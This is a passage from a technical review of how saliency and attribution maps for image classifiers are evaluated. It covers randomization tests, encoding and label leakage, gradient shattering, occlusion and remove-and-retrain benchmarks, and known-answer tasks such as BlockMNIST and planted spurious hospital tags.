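All this assumes that the experimenter explains whichever class each network predicts. Many attribution methods take the class as an input. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls a method class-dependent if its map e(x, c) for image x differs between at least two classes c. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are class-dependent.

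If the experimenter requests the map for "3" from both networks, the method returns the same stored picture both times and fails both tests. Fixing the class is the better procedure, since otherwise randomization can change the class being explained as well as the network. But some methods take no class as input, and a designer could build the class-picture method the same way. Comparing the maps of two different 3s would still show that the picture depends only on the class, but neither test includes that comparison.

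### Each pixel's correlation with the label

The second map never consults a network. For a chosen class, it gives each pixel its correlation with the label across the training images, where the label is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. Here is an example with four training images and three pixels:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Score, true labels | Score, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
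| Pixel A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pixel B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pixel C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| True label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Shuffled label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | | |

The map passes the label test because shuffling breaks the link between pixels and labels. On the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the shuffled scores are chance correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.004. They are about as likely to be positive as negative, so their signed correlation with the original map averages about zero. But neighbouring pixels tend to be bright together, so the correlation for a single shuffle can be further from zero than it would be with independent noise.

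The designer has to use correlation rather than covariance to pass with absolute scores too. Covariance also depends on how much each pixel varies across the images. Shuffling the labels doesn't change that variation, so the maps from before and after would share it as a factor.

The map fails the weight test. Re-initializing the network doesn't alter the training data, so the map stays the same and every similarity score is 1.

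Even as a description of the data, the map can miss every variable that affects the label. In one synthetic dataset used in *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026), the label's probability depends only on the product X₁X₂ of two independent bell-curve variables. Reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged, so each variable has zero correlation with the label.

### What each test probes

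| Map | Weight test | Label test |
|---|---|---|
| Class picture for each network's own prediction | pass | pass |
| Class picture for one fixed class | fail | fail |
| Label correlation for one fixed class | fail | pass |
| Label correlation for each network's own prediction | pass | pass |

The weight test changes only the network's weights. The label test changes the training labels and, through retraining, the weights as well, so a map can pass it by depending on either one. Hash-seeded noise passes only because the weights change, and the label-correlation map passes only because the labels change.

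Both tests compare maps of the same image, so neither measures faithfulness, which concerns the path from input to output. Adebayo and colleagues wrote that many other transformations were worth investigating.

The fixed-class correlation map does not pass both tests, but a designer can easily repair it by returning the correlation map of whichever class the network predicts, as in the last row of the table. If the classes are the same size, the ten correlation maps sum to zero at every pixel, so the calculation for the class pictures applies again.

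The correlation map might still interest someone studying the data. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) distinguish explaining data, which means finding inputs that predict the real label, from explaining a model, which means finding inputs that predict the model's output. They observe that the literature often confuses the two. Presenting the correlation map as an explanation of a network makes the same mistake, because the map is at most a crude explanation of the data.

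### Explanations that encode the prediction

Real methods have produced maps much like the class picture. Some explanation methods train two networks together. A selector picks a few input features, and a predictor predicts the class from those features alone. High accuracy is supposed to show that the selector found the important features.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, ran one such method, L2X, on MNIST and let it select a single pixel per image. The predictor reached 96.0% accuracy because the selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the answer in the position of the chosen pixel. They also prove that, for labels without noise, one feature is enough to encode the class if there are at least as many features as classes.

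EVAL-X is an evaluator built to detect the code. It learns from images with randomly masked pixels, so it cannot learn what each position stands for. Given the same single pixels, it was 11.4% accurate, close to guessing.

Puli and colleagues give a general definition. Suppose a method selects the features v of an input, and those features have the values a. Let E_v be 1 when the method selects v and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, the label y still depends on E_v once the values are known, so that

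q(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ q(y | x_v = a)

In other words, knowing which features the method chose helps to predict the label beyond what the values of those features reveal.

Their example has three inputs, a, b and c, each a fair coin flip. When c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and when c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. An explanation selects a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and never shows c. Suppose it selects a, and a = 1:

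1. From the value alone, c is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the label is 1 with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7.
2. The choice of a also reveals that c = 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

The explanation is therefore encoding, and it conceals an input that matters in every case.

EVAL-X can still score such an explanation above one that doesn't encode. The score is the average log-probability of the label given the selected values. Here it is 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.44, while an explanation that always selects c encodes nothing and scores −0.69. Puli and colleagues prove that the best possible EVAL-X score always belongs to an explanation without encoding. In this example, however, reaching that score takes two features, so an explanation limited to one feature can't reach it.

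They therefore propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for the information the selection adds about the label. In the example, that information is 0.10 nats (a unit of information based on natural logarithms). With the penalty weight of 20 they use in their experiments, the encoding explanation's score drops to about −2.5.

They also found encoding in the language model Llama 3. They asked the model to judge the sentiment of short reviews and select every word it had relied on. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the movie, and some reviews had a second sentence with an instruction to swap them. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the movie but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

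The class picture meets this definition of encoding if we treat its highest-scored pixels as the selection. The positions of those pixels reveal the predicted class, which their values usually don't fully determine. But the fixed-class correlation map selects the same pixels for every image, and a constant selection is Puli and colleagues' simple example of an explanation without encoding. The absence of encoding is therefore not evidence that a map describes the model.

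In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) describe a method they built to cheat EVAL-X. It is the most similar published method to both constructions. They used the training data to compute how much more often each word appears under one label than under the others. For a new movie review, they highlighted the words most typical of the model's predicted label, and they used nothing else from the model.

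EVAL-X had an accuracy of 83.7% with ten highlighted words and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the model itself. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10% as detection, so the method was not detected. It also looks more natural than a stored picture because each review gets its own highlights. It would do worse than the class picture in a randomization test, because with two equally common labels, a randomized model's unrelated prediction would differ from the original only half the time.

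### Label leakage

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath study a related problem that arises when a method receives the true label of the example it explains. Write F for the true probabilities in the data and x_top for the highest-scored features. A method leaks the label if

E[log F(y | x_top)] > E[log F(y | x)]

On average, the selected features predict the label better than all the features do. Selecting features cannot create real evidence, so the improvement in prediction must come from the label that the method received.

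Their example is a hospital discharge note containing the phrase "denies chest pain". The full note implies a 55% chance that the patient will be readmitted. A method explaining the prediction "readmitted" can give "denies" a low score, and without that word the note may seem to imply an 80% chance.

A method without access to the true label provably can't leak it on average, so using the predicted class instead prevents this leakage. For some inputs, though, the selected features can still make the predicted class look more likely than the full input does. A doctor who reads only the highlighted text could then miss the evidence against the prediction.

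Both papers by Jethani et al. mention the randomization results only in passing, as evidence against gradient methods. Puli et al. and Hsia et al. do not discuss the randomization tests, so the following argument is this report's own. A map that encodes the prediction changes whenever randomization changes the prediction, so the encoding that makes it a poor explanation can also let it pass both tests.

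Encoding can also skew the results of tests that do alter the input. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of the removed region alone can reveal the class and distort the score. A classifier retrained on images masked according to the class picture can learn to recognize the ten mask shapes. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a removal test called ROAD to its evaluation for this reason.

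Ellinson and colleagues trace part of the problem to replacing unselected features with a fixed value such as zero. Suppose a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea above it, so temperature matters every day. If the selector and predictor train together, the selector can set temperature to zero on all warm days, and the predictor can learn that zero means warm. The explanation then omits temperature on those days without any loss of accuracy. Ellinson and colleagues instead replace unselected features with random values of the same feature from the data, which gives the predictor no fixed signal to learn. They found no leakage with this method in their experiments.

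### Whether the predicted class counts as information about the model

The class picture conveys only the model's prediction, which with ten classes is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per image. The reader already has the prediction and wants to know what led to it, so the picture adds nothing.

Two classifiers may both label a photograph "wolf", one because of the animal's face and the other because of the snow. The class picture, like the switching map, is the same for both.

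A stronger version of the objection is that removing the snow from many photographs and checking whether the class picture changes would reveal what the model relies on. However, the printed class label would change for the same photographs, so the evidence comes from altering the photographs and not from the scores in the map.

A strong relationship between saliency maps and predictions is not enough to trust a method, because a method that shows one fixed picture per predicted class also produces maps completely determined by the prediction. A weak relationship is still a reason to doubt a method. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) intervened on inputs and training settings to measure how strongly saliency maps relate to predictions. They found the relationship far from ideal, and further from it in better-performing models.

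## Raw gradients that outrank more faithful maps

Researchers often publish gradient maps as explanations, unlike stored pictures of the predicted class. On the weight randomization test, the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients score better than guided backpropagation and LRP. The order reverses when the test corrupts the image instead of the weights. Binder and colleagues use this result to argue against ranking methods by randomization, and they attribute part of the reversal to noise in the gradients.

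### Opposite rankings

Binder and colleagues used three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and averaged results over the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. For the weight test, they used cascading randomization and SSIM.

Their second test was occlusion, which hides the highest-scored parts of an image and measures how far the model's output falls:

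1. Make a blurred copy of the image.
2. Average the attribution scores over square regions 15 pixels wide (8 pixels in a second run).
3. Replace the highest-scored region with the same region from the blurred copy, then the next highest, up to 30 regions.
4. Record the softmax score as the replacements accumulate. A faster fall counts as a more faithful map.

Thirty separate regions of the larger size cover about 13% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colors, so the altered image looks less unnatural than one with random patches pasted in.

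The three gradient-based methods scored best under randomization, with the lowest SSIM. Under occlusion, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP substantially outperformed all three.

The VGG16 results in *Hidden Monotonicity* are partly consistent with this. Selectivity measures how quickly the output falls as the highest-scored features are removed. Pixel flipping is based on a similar idea.

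| Method | Selectivity (lower is better) | Pixel flipping, first 5 steps (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 3.19 | 0.218 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.28 | 0.281 |
| Random scores | 3.57 | 0.203 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.84 | 0.262 |

Integrated gradients did worse than random scores on selectivity but beat both random scores and this version of LRP on pixel flipping. The comparison also favors LRP and guided backpropagation, because the researchers picked a suitable layer for each but used integrated gradients only at the input.

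Guided backpropagation is an awkward example of a more faithful method, because its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a network's weights. Its good results under occlusion may have little to do with the particular network. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, and blurring changes an image most where there are edges and texture, and hardly at all in a patch of clear sky. An edge detector might therefore also score well on the occlusion test, but Binder and colleagues did not include one, or a random ranking, in their comparison. The results for LRP are better evidence that a method can rank below raw gradients on the weight test and still track what the model uses.

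### Gradient shattering

Gradients in deep ReLU networks can behave like noise. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) described this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, a study of why very deep networks are hard to train. Their simplest example is a random network that maps one number to another, with 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk, but with 24 layers it jumped about like white noise.

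The reason is that a ReLU network's gradient is a sum over paths from input to output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, but only if every ReLU along it is active. Suppose each layer has N units and the weights have mean 0 and variance 2/N, a standard choice for ReLU networks. Suppose also that half of the units in each layer are active for any one input, and a quarter are active for both of any two inputs, as if coin flips decided which units were active. Then:

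1. For a single input, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by N × ½ × 2/N = 1, so the variance stays at 1.
2. Only paths that are active for both inputs contribute to the covariance of their gradients. Each layer therefore multiplies the covariance by N × ¼ × 2/N = ½.
3. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L.

With ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001. The gradient at one image then says almost nothing about the gradient at another.

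The gradient is still the exact rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. But if that rate is completely different for a slightly different image, it is a poor guide to the effect of blurring a whole region. This may be why gradients do badly under occlusion. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a path of images, which removes some of the noise.

Binder and colleagues apply this result to trained networks, but Balduzzi and colleagues proved it only for networks with freshly initialized weights and expected shattering to decrease during training. Skip connections also weaken shattering. With skip connections alone, the correlation falls as (3/4)^L. If the network also uses batch normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer, the correlation falls only as 1/√L. For 100 such layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a typical correlation of 0.1, or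 0.7 if each layer's own contribution is scaled down to a tenth.

All three networks in the occlusion comparison have skip connections or something close to them, and EfficientNet-B0 uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. Shattering should therefore be milder in these networks than the 1/2^L formula suggests. The occlusion results alone are not enough to determine how much shattering remains after training.

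### A squared error close to 2

Binder and colleagues also found signs of noise when they measured the change by mean squared error. For scaled maps with a mean of zero, this error is 2 − 2r, where r is their ordinary correlation, so independent noise gives 2. The gradient and integrated gradients scored close to 2 on the real networks. Binder and colleagues call this conspicuous because strong shattering would produce a covariance near zero.

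But the sign argument from the section on input times noise predicts the same average without any shattering. Suppose a smooth, noise-free gradient map had a correlation of +0.6 with the original under half of the draws and −0.6 under the other half. The error would be 0.8 in the first case and 3.2 in the second, averaging exactly 2. Guided backpropagation lacks this symmetry because it discards negative values during the backward pass.

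A score near 2 is therefore consistent with shattering but does not establish it. Errors close to 2 for each individual draw would be stronger evidence, as would a near-zero correlation between absolute scores.

### Features that stay irrelevant

Noise explains why gradients score well. Binder and colleagues give a separate explanation for LRP's poor scores, arguing that a faithful map should keep some of its shape when the upper layers are randomized.

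In cascading randomization, the lower layers keep their trained weights until the end. Write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the part that is still trained and g is the part that the experimenter has randomized. If φ does not respond to a pixel, nothing about that pixel reaches g, so f cannot respond to it either, whatever weights g has. A faithful map must give the pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization. These shared zeros raise the similarity between the two maps, and the only way for a method to avoid them is to put something false in their place.

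Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomized everything above it, using five different random seeds. They computed LRP maps for photographs labelled "tench" (a fish), "golf ball" and "church". The outline of the fish, the contours of the fingers holding it, the ball and the flagstick stood out both before and after randomization. The surface of the lake, the grass and the skin had little relevance in either case. They then explained the total activation at layer 12, without reference to any class, and the lake and the grass were already faint.

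The last result can also be read as evidence of a weakness in LRP. If a map of general activity at layer 12 looks much like the map for "tench", the "tench" map may reveal little about why the network chose that class over others. The similarity score would be high whether the method correctly marks the lake as irrelevant or fails to use the upper layers at all.

Comparing the calculations behind the maps can help separate these cases. *Playing the network backward* treats the backward pass of LRP or the gradient as a probability distribution over routes through the network, and measures the distance between two such distributions. Under cascading randomization, this distance separated trained networks from randomized ones even where the pixel maps remained similar. Similar maps can therefore come from quite different calculations, and summing many routes into one score per pixel removes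 the added sensitivity to randomization.

### Signals that go around the randomized layer

When a layer is randomized, skip connections preserve part of the attribution map as well as irrelevance. As in the ResNet-34 example from the section on irrelevant gradients, part of the signal bypasses the randomized layer. The map for that part stays the same under any method that explains a sum by adding the explanations of its parts.

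Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34 at several depths and plotted all 1,000 logits from before against those from after. The two sets were clearly correlated, so the network still computed much of what it had before. They also used LRP to split the attribution map into the part that went through the randomized layer and the part that went around it. Only the first part changed much, and it was the weaker of the two.

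This argument is strongest when the experimenter randomizes each layer independently. Cascading randomization starts with the output layer, so from the first step the logits no longer match the original model's, although the features below that layer may still be the same.

### Strong activations usually stay strong

The third reason for similarity applies to any ReLU network. A unit in the first random layer multiplies each activation from the trained layer below by a new random weight and adds the results. Large activations tend to dominate this sum.

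Binder and colleagues make this precise in their Theorem 2. Take two groups of non-negative activations, X_L and X_S, such that every activation in X_L is at least K times as large as every activation in X_S. Draw the weights independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Given that the large group's total contribution is positive, the small group's total matches or exceeds it with probability at most

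P = ½ − (1/π) arctan(K/γ), where γ = √(|X_S| / |X_L|)

and |X_S| and |X_L| are the numbers of activations in the two groups.

Here is a case with K = 10 and groups of equal size. Five activations equal 10, five equal 1, and the weights have variance σ²:

1. The large group's total is normal with mean 0 and variance 5 × 10² × σ² = 500σ².
2. The small group's total is normal with mean 0 and variance 5 × 1² × σ² = 5σ².
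3. The ratio of two independent normal variables with mean 0 follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. Its scale is the ratio of the standard deviations, √(5/500) = 0.1.
4. The small total reaches the large one when this ratio is at least 1. The probability is ½ − (1/π) arctan(10) ≈ 0.032.

The small group's total exceeds the large group's about 3% of the time. If we compare the absolute values of the totals instead, the probability rises to about 6%.

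A large enough number of small activations can still win:

| K | Small activations per large one | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.148 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.250 |

For heat maps, the average contribution per activation matters more than the total because it determines how bright a region looks. Binder and colleagues show that γ is inverted when the average is used. In the last row of the table, the small group has the higher average with a probability of only 0.003.

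They checked whether real activations are uneven enough for this to matter. For each layer of the three networks, they compared the top 5%, 10% and 15% of activations with various groups from the bottom half, again over 1,000 images. The probabilities were mostly low, partly because many activations are exactly zero (at least 30% in most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121).

The step from activations to attribution scores requires another assumption, that if two inputs both raise a unit's activation, the one that raises it more must get a score at least as large. Binder and colleagues prove this for gradient × input, for Shapley values (which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features) and for a common LRP rule. It does not hold for the plain gradient, whose score for an input depends only on the weight, not on how active the input is. The theorem therefore gives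 no reason to expect the plain gradient's map to keep its shape, and the gradient has an advantage on the weight test even before noise is considered.

The theorem covers a single unit, and extending it to a whole network relies on the example maps. It supports the claim that some similarity between the maps before and after randomization is correct. This matters for ranking because a method that removes that similarity gets a better score even though its map is less accurate.

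### Removing pixels and retraining

Like other deletion tests, occlusion may lower the output only because the altered image looks strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to fix this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a procedure called remove and retrain (ROAR). They replaced the highest-scored pixels in every training and test image with the average color, then trained a new network on the altered data. If the new network was still accurate, the replaced pixels had not been essential.

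Removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs cut the original ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the images' unfamiliar appearance.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes), training five networks for each setting. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking of the pixels at every share of pixels removed. They also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad did not help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

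At the time, this looked like strong evidence that widely used methods were failing, including two that had passed the weight test at least in part. Guided backpropagation did about as badly as the gradient, so the result does not match the ranking that Binder and colleagues later found. The signs of the scores partly explain the result. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods, so that strongly negative pixels counted as important, all three did slightly better than random.

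### Problems with the retraining benchmark

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is a different model, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) notes that conclusions drawn from the retrained network may not hold for the original. For example, suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A perfect map gives the first pixel all the credit. After that pixel is removed, the new network learns to use the second, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the perfect map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues hoped to detect such redundancy by removing more and more pixels until the accuracy dropped sharply.

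The shape of the gaps can also give away the answer, as the encoding examples in the previous section suggest. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* splits the information that a retrained network can use into three terms. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels, x′ the image after removal, and I the information that two quantities share:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

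The first term is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the benchmark is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third would offset the second, but it is zero if the network can detect exactly which pixels are missing, as it can when they all have the same fill color.

The second term can be very large. On CIFAR-10, a classifier given only the masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. This may be another reason gradients did worse than random on ROAR. A mask from a real method can reveal the class and keep the retrained network accurate, while a random mask reveals nothing about the class.

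The same study proposed ROAD, which fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the mask is hard to see. With a fixed fill color, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight methods (correlation −0.01). ROAD raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining largely unnecessary, which cut computing time by about 99%.

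Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a further bias in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They used masks that had nothing to do with any model and trained networks to recognize 200 bird species from what was left:

| Share of image removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

The masks are equally uninformative, but the rectangle scores far better on ROAR because a network can't fill in a large gap from its surroundings. Song and colleagues then slightly blurred the maps of real methods. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it can't make a map more informative about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Hooker and colleagues had observed that their two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects while the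 others removed scattered pixels, so mask shape may also explain part of those methods' success.

Song and colleagues also prove that a map containing no information about the model can outscore an informative one. Suppose two features are independent coin flips and the label equals the first. An informative map gives the higher score to whichever feature the model is said to rely on. Half the time that is the second feature, and removing it leaves the label readable from the first. A fixed map that always ranks the first feature on top contains no information about the model, but removing its top feature always makes the label unreadable, so it gets the best possible score. The label-correlation map of the previous section would do the same.

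### What occlusion can decide

Binder and colleagues did not retrain their networks, so their test concerns the model being explained. But the bias towards smooth maps may still affect it. They averaged the scores over regions of 15 by 15 pixels, which shrinks independent noise to a fifteenth of its size but leaves unchanged any score that neighbouring pixels share. A method with scattered scores is therefore at a disadvantage in choosing regions, even if it scores some individual pixels correctly.

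They accept that occlusion is imperfect, because it makes an image partly implausible and different ways of altering the image give different results. Its advantage, in their view, is that it examines a property of the trained model that people want explained. Randomization turns that model into one nobody would use, and they find it unclear what practical property the size of the resulting change measures.

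The choice of removal test can also reverse a ranking. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common measures can give their best scores to opposite explanations of the same output. Two of these measures are comprehensiveness (how far the score falls when the selected features are removed) and sufficiency (how far it falls when only those features remain).

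A made-up wolf classifier shows how they can differ. It gives a photograph with two ears and snow a 0.9 probability of showing a wolf. Removing one ear leaves the probability at 0.9, and removing both lowers it to 0.2. Without the snow, the probability is 0.7 with either one or two ears.

| Selected feature | Fall when removed (higher is better) | Fall when kept alone (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
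| Left ear | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Snow | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |

Removing one feature at a time ranks the snow above the left ear, because the right ear can stand in for the left, while keeping only one feature ranks the ear higher. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such measures reflect different reasonable definitions of faithfulness, and that anyone choosing between them has to justify the choice by what the explanation is for. The occlusion test that Binder and colleagues used removes features, so it can undervalue those that have a substitute elsewhere in the image.

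The weight test still cannot rank methods, because noise would still lower the similarity scores and a faithful map would still have to keep its zeros. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check. Used that way, it makes guided backpropagation suspect wherever its map does not measurably change, regardless of its occlusion score. An LRP map that changes partly and a gradient map that changes almost completely both pass, and neither ranks above the other.

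The reporting checklist by Sarpong and Commey also lists the two kinds of evidence as separate items: at least one randomization check, and at least one measure of faithfulness, such as infidelity, comprehensiveness or a deletion score.

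## How passing methods do when the right answer is known

Occlusion and remove-and-retrain both test a map by altering images, and the kind of alteration can change how methods rank. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by building a task in which they decide which part of an image determines its label. If a network learns to predict that label accurately, they know roughly what a correct map should highlight before they compute one.

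### Half-digits, added shapes and paired photographs

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks of this kind to question the weight randomization test. They describe the test as a causal graph with four variables: the task T, the image X, the model M (trained or random) and the map S. The image and the model both affect the map. The task affects the image, which comes from the task's dataset, and the model, which trains on that dataset. This creates a second connection between model and map:

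M ← T → X → S

The choice of task therefore confounds the comparison, as with MNIST images that contain nothing but a digit. The standard correction is to compare the maps separately for each task and then average:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. The test reduces to the original when it uses only natural tasks, such as ordinary digit recognition.

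Suppose ordinary digit recognition and telling whole digits from half-digits are equally likely tasks, and half of the images in the second task lack the bottom part. A whole digit is then twice as likely to come from ordinary recognition, so the two tasks get weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Guided backpropagation's map changes clearly only on the half-digit task, but the weighted average is still not zero, so the method passes, as does the gradient.

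The correction makes the test easier to pass, because a method normally passes if its map changes on at least one task. Hash-seeded noise would pass on every task.

The other two experiments are more informative because the correct map is easier to specify. In one, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST image. They trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. For the same image, the maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

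The last experiment used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label was always the class of the first group's photograph, which could be on either side. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among five labels. Its maps highlighted the espresso and left out the other photograph. Maps from a random network and from a pretrained network without fine-tuning highlighted both photographs.

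The gradient and guided backpropagation both gave accurate maps in these two experiments. Both also pass the corrected weight test, so Yona and Greenfeld say the test may be too weak and gives no reason to prefer the gradient over guided backpropagation. The experiments provide only example maps, without scores, so we can't tell which method is more accurate. But the maps show that a method can fail the original test and still find the right object.

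### Gradients that mark the wrong half of the image

Shah and colleagues found that the gradient can fail on a task almost as simple. As described earlier, they trained new networks on images that kept only the highest-scored or only the lowest-scored pixels. For each share k of the pixels, their measure is

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with only the bottom k

A random ranking scores zero on average.

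They compared ordinary networks with robustly trained ones. In robust training, each image is first altered slightly in the way most likely to cause an error, and the network learns from the altered version. The results for gradients of the logit, averaged over five runs, were:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), small fully connected network | positive | positive and higher |
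| Fashion MNIST, small fully connected network | about zero for most k | positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | negative for k below 40% | largely positive |
| Ten-class ImageNet, ResNet-18 | negative for k below 40% | largely positive |

On the house numbers, with 10% of the pixels kept, robust training raised the score by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points.

Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a dataset with a known answer, to avoid relying on retrained networks. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed square pattern that is unrelated to the label. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

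Both ordinary and robust networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the square pattern changed almost no predictions. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted the pattern as well as the digit, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the ordinary networks' gradients became correct too. They call the original fault "feature leakage", meaning that the gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images, even if it isn't there in the image being explained.

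A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose an input has ten features, and the label depends on a single +1 or −1 placed somewhere among the first five. The function

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

classifies every input correctly. If x₂ = 1 and all the other features are 0, the output comes entirely from x₂, but the gradient gives all five features a score of 1.

A linear model has the same gradient for every input, so it could not do better. Shah and colleagues prove that the problem can remain in a network flexible enough to avoid it. In their theorem:

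1. The input has d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains the signal, and every block contains a little noise.
2. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and is infinitely wide.
3. There is a classifier with the largest possible margin (the smallest score it gives in favor of a correct label) whose gradient has the same non-zero size on each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero on the rest.

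Earlier theory implies that gradient descent on such a network, if it converges, reaches a classifier with the largest margin. Networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved as the theorem describes. But after robust training, only the block containing the signal was highlighted.

Whether leakage is an error depends on what the map is supposed to show. In the linear example, the gradient correctly shows that raising x₁ would raise the output, but it is wrong as an account of where this output came from. Gradient × input gives the right answer here, a score of 1 for x₂ and 0 for everything else, but only because the other features are zero. In BlockMNIST, the square pattern has bright pixels, so multiplying by the input would not remove it from the map.

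### Looking for a hospital tag

Engineers often use attribution maps to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this use in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training models to rely on a planted signal. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared in training images of only one class.

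They then checked that each model had learned the signal. They took images that the model did not assign to the chosen class, added the signal, and counted how many switched to that class. A model counted as relying on the signal if more than 85% of the images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

For an image with the tag, the correct map for a model that relies on it marks only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare each method's map with this correct map. They made the same comparison for normal models, whose maps should not resemble it. In each cell below, the first number is for a model that relies on the tag and the second is for a normal model:

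| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The first numbers show some success, since every method put a good deal of its score on a visible tag when the model relied on it. But the second numbers are nearly as high. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal models resembled a tag-only map more closely than the maps of models that relied on the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a model relied on it when the model had ignored it.

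Guided backpropagation came closest to the correct map on all three tasks, including bone age, where the 2018 study found that its maps barely changed when all the weights were replaced. It also produced the most false alarms. Its score may be high partly because SSIM gives high scores to patches that are blank in both maps, and a tag-only map is mostly blank.

An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag might look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of tag-reliant and normal models on such images. On bone age, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation, so its maps gave little sign that anything was wrong. It was 0.37 for the gradient, but gradient maps also differ between two training runs of the same network, so a difference alone isn't evidence of a hidden tag. For the blurred background, every method did poorly even when the researchers knew what to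 look for.

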